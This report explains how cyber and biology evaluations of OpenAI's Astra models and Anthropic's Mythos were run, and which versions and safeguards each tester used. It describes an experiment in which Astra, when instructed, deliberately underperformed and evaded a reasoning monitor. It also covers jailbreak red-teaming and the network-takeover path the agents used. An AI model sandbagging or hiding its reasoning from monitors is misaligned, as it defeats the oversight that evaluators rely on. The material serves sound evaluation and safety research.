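On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The range emulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI did not build an attack path into it, so the agents had to find their own.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) clearly states near the start that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. However, "safeguards disabled" could describe either of two setups. In its July tests, AISI switched off the classifiers but left the refusals in place, while for GPT-5.5 it also had a checkpoint with fewer refusals.

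The agents started with network access but no login details for the company's systems. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator account in the research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the cost of a typical successful attempt.

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
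| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

A criminal group could easily afford either sum, but it couldn't simply buy the configuration that AISI tested, because OpenAI's public products have their safeguards on.

Faults and missing defenses in the range made the task easier. A misconfigured router let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to alerts. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly with its virtual machines.

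Other choices probably lowered the agents' performance. AISI says a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the results. Because there are errors in both directions, the Zero Energy result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attacker with unrestricted access could do to a similar network.

A test without safeguards is still a reasonable guide for defenders, who can't count on safeguards to hold attackers back. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defence, used the result to urge them to revisit their risk assessments. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

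When AISI tested how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra, the user interface didn't consistently supply summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyber runs. AISI intends to use such summaries to monitor its cyber evaluations, so the interface a developer provides can affect how safely testers can run the model, even if it doesn't affect the score.

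### How OpenAI rates cyber capability

Developers also test their own models, usually before any outsider sees them. OpenAI rates cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs. Its top rating, "Critical", applies if a model meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
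- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Both conditions concern what the model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. Refusals during the test are therefore a source of error, and the best version to test is one that doesn't refuse.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, one level below Critical. To rule out Critical, it gave the model a large amount of compute and had it search for several days for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. GPT-5.5 found credible weaknesses but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributes this mainly to the model's poor judgement about which leads deserved more effort and how to turn a crash into control of the program.

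OpenAI's description of the test doesn't state whether the model had its normal refusals, but the diagnosis of why it failed partly makes up for this. If refusals had caused the failures, the records should have shown abandoned requests instead of days of work on unpromising crashes. An analysis of why a model failed can therefore support a low rating even when readers don't know exactly which version the developer tested.

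In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical. For the tests against real software, OpenAI ran it in the standard Codex agent at its "Ultra" reasoning setting. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI didn't let them suggest ideas or steer the research. Besides the browser exploit described earlier, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

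OpenAI's ban on expert help makes it easier to attribute the result to the agent, as the Critical definition requires. The ban would be wrong for estimating what a skilled hacking team could do with Astra, because the team would steer Astra.

OpenAI doesn't specify in its cyber results whether Astra had its normal refusals. This doesn't affect the ExploitBench score, because Astra got full marks. But refusals could account for some of the failures on Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its agents. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

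In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A version of Astra with fewer refusals might have done better, although the hardest targets may still have been too difficult for it.

### Clearer reporting in biology

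In its biology results for Astra, OpenAI is more specific about which models it tested. It reports a helpful-only model's scores alongside Astra's on three tests of biological design and prediction.

| Biology test | Astra | Helpful-only model | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which coronavirus variants enter cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | Higher |
| Predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria | 13.13 | 12.58 | Lower |
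| Picking the protein that binds to a target | 0.0% | 0.0% | Higher |

The helpful-only model did slightly better on two tests and the same on the third. None of its scores crossed the level OpenAI had chosen as a warning sign, so refusals don't explain why Astra stayed below it. Cyber results in the same format would answer the question Sandbox Bench leaves open.

On its easier biology tests, OpenAI accounts for refusals by recalculating the score with every refusal and deliberately limited answer counted as a success. Astra correctly answered 38 of the 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge (63.33%), well below the 80% baseline. It refused or deliberately limited its answers to another 16, and counting those as successes raised its score to 90%.

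Astra needed to answer ten of the 16 refused questions correctly to reach 80%. It answered about 86% of the other 44 correctly, so it would probably have got ten right unless the refused questions were much harder. Running the helpful-only model on the 16 questions would measure this directly.

SecureBio also had fuller access to Astra than to GPT-5.5. For capability tests, it received a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only checkpoint, both with OpenAI's classifiers off. It also received two safeguarded configurations. A high refusal rate had limited part of SecureBio's analysis of GPT-5.5, and a helpful-only checkpoint largely removes that problem.

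SecureBio compared Astra and Sol using the helpful-only checkpoint of each. On a test of evading DNA-order screening, Astra scored 0.728 and Sol scored 0.726. Neither checkpoint had been trained to refuse, so readers can take the scores as a comparison of skill. SecureBio tested the safeguards on a separate configuration, which refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones.

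Even a helpful-only model gives a misleading score if it deliberately does badly. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately answered wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

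OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly hid its abilities. Astra hid its abilities when instructed to, which doesn't show that it would choose to. The problem mainly affects low ratings, since a model may know how to write an exploit that it doesn't produce in testing. High ratings are less affected because a model can't fake an exploit that runs on a real browser.

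### Testing Astra's safeguards

OpenAI tested the layers of Astra's protection both separately and together. Its basic jailbreak tests used the main model without the production classifiers. Astra withstood 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had designed these prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the gap may exaggerate the improvement. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise them.

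Those scores apply to the refusals alone. OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns tested the model together with its safeguards, so the system they tested was close to the product. The company hired four private organisations and gave them an interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. This feedback, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't get, made weaknesses easier to find. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches, which drew on even more inside information, did find jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations.

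Under the criteria, once testers show that a jailbreak gets past the policy, OpenAI runs the jailbroken model on ExploitBench to measure how much of its ability remains. Most jailbreak tests omit this step. Long, strange prompts can make a model worse at the task. In the formula for effective success, this would lower *c*, the success rate of an attacker who evades the safeguards, below the rate that testers measure with the safeguards off.

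OpenAI also continued testing some of GPT-5.6's safeguards during a limited preview, before it released the model widely. It had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Like low-rate production of a weapon, the preview let testers examine the real product before most customers had it.

Testers also have to choose which settings to use within a product. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* described testing capability at maximum reasoning effort to estimate the most the models could do. For safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, OpenAI used the lowest setting available to customers because it covers the vast majority of use.

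Each setting fits its purpose, but safety results at the lowest setting may not hold for an agent that works on one problem for hours. An attacker can choose the highest setting, and in the July incident OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board at higher reasoning effort. A cyber product therefore needs safety tests at both the lowest and highest settings.

### A stronger model with tighter limits

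In November 2026, OpenAI published a new card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical. It had rated GPT-6 Sol only High in September. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

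OpenAI tightened its default limits on higher-risk cyber requests because of these results. It acknowledges that both new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. A security firm that compared the public products by their exploit scores could therefore choose the less helpful one.

The refusals changed during testing as well. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after it saw them become less resistant to jailbreaks. Those early results therefore describe a version with different refusals from the released one. Under the retesting rule described earlier, testers should repeat their jailbreak tests on the released version. The exploit scores probably remain valid if OpenAI changed nothing but the refusals.

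OpenAI has begun to document some versions separately. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a card for GPT-6 Cyber, the further-trained model for vetted customers, and updates to the cards for several ordinary models. The separate card makes it harder to confuse GPT-6 Cyber's results with Astra's. But the results for Daybreak Blue appear in Astra's card, so readers need to check which access tier each figure describes.

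### Anthropic's choice

Anthropic measures cyber ability on Mythos, the version that vetted defenders use, and tests its public safeguards on Fable. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its report.

Mythos is arguably more production-representative than a helpful-only model because customers receive it, but any tendency to refuse that remains in its weights could lower its score. Refusals can't have lowered the score much on the Firefox test, where Mythos 5.1 nearly always succeeded, but they might on tasks that look more like crimes.

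Comparing models from different developers is difficult because "safeguards off" can mean different things. For Mythos, it means that Anthropic has lifted its classifiers, while OpenAI has given government testers checkpoints with fewer trained refusals as well. If Mythos scored lower than such a checkpoint on the same cyber range, it could be less skilled or it could have refused more often. Testers could tell which by counting refusals in both sets of runs.

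### Which version each tester used

| Tester and model | Test article | Safeguards | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI experts, GPT-5.5 | Launch version, with a reduced-refusal checkpoint as backup | Refusals partly avoided; classifiers not stated | How much could the model help someone who can get past its refusals? |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 capability | Launch and reduced-refusal checkpoints; which one produced the scores not stated | Not stated for each score | How well can the model hack? |
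| AISI, GPT-5.5 safeguards | Version with a configuration issue | On, but AISI couldn't verify the final ones | Could experts break the earlier safeguards? |
| AISI, Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber safeguards disabled | Can the models take over a hardened network that has no security team? |
| CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 | K3 and closed US models | US system-level safeguards off | How far is K3 behind in ability? |
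| OpenAI, Astra capability | Astra in Codex at high reasoning effort, for the tests on real software | Not stated | Has the model reached Critical? |
| OpenAI, Astra refusals | Main model alone | Refusals on, classifiers off | How well do the refusals resist known jailbreaks? |
| Private red teams, Astra | Model with its safeguards, plus feedback on what they blocked | On | Can skilled outsiders find a serious jailbreak? |
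| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 (biology) | Two pre-release checkpoints, slightly different from the release | Filters off, refusals on | What does the model know, and what does it refuse? |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | The vetted defenders' version | Classifiers off | How capable is the model behind Fable 5.1? |
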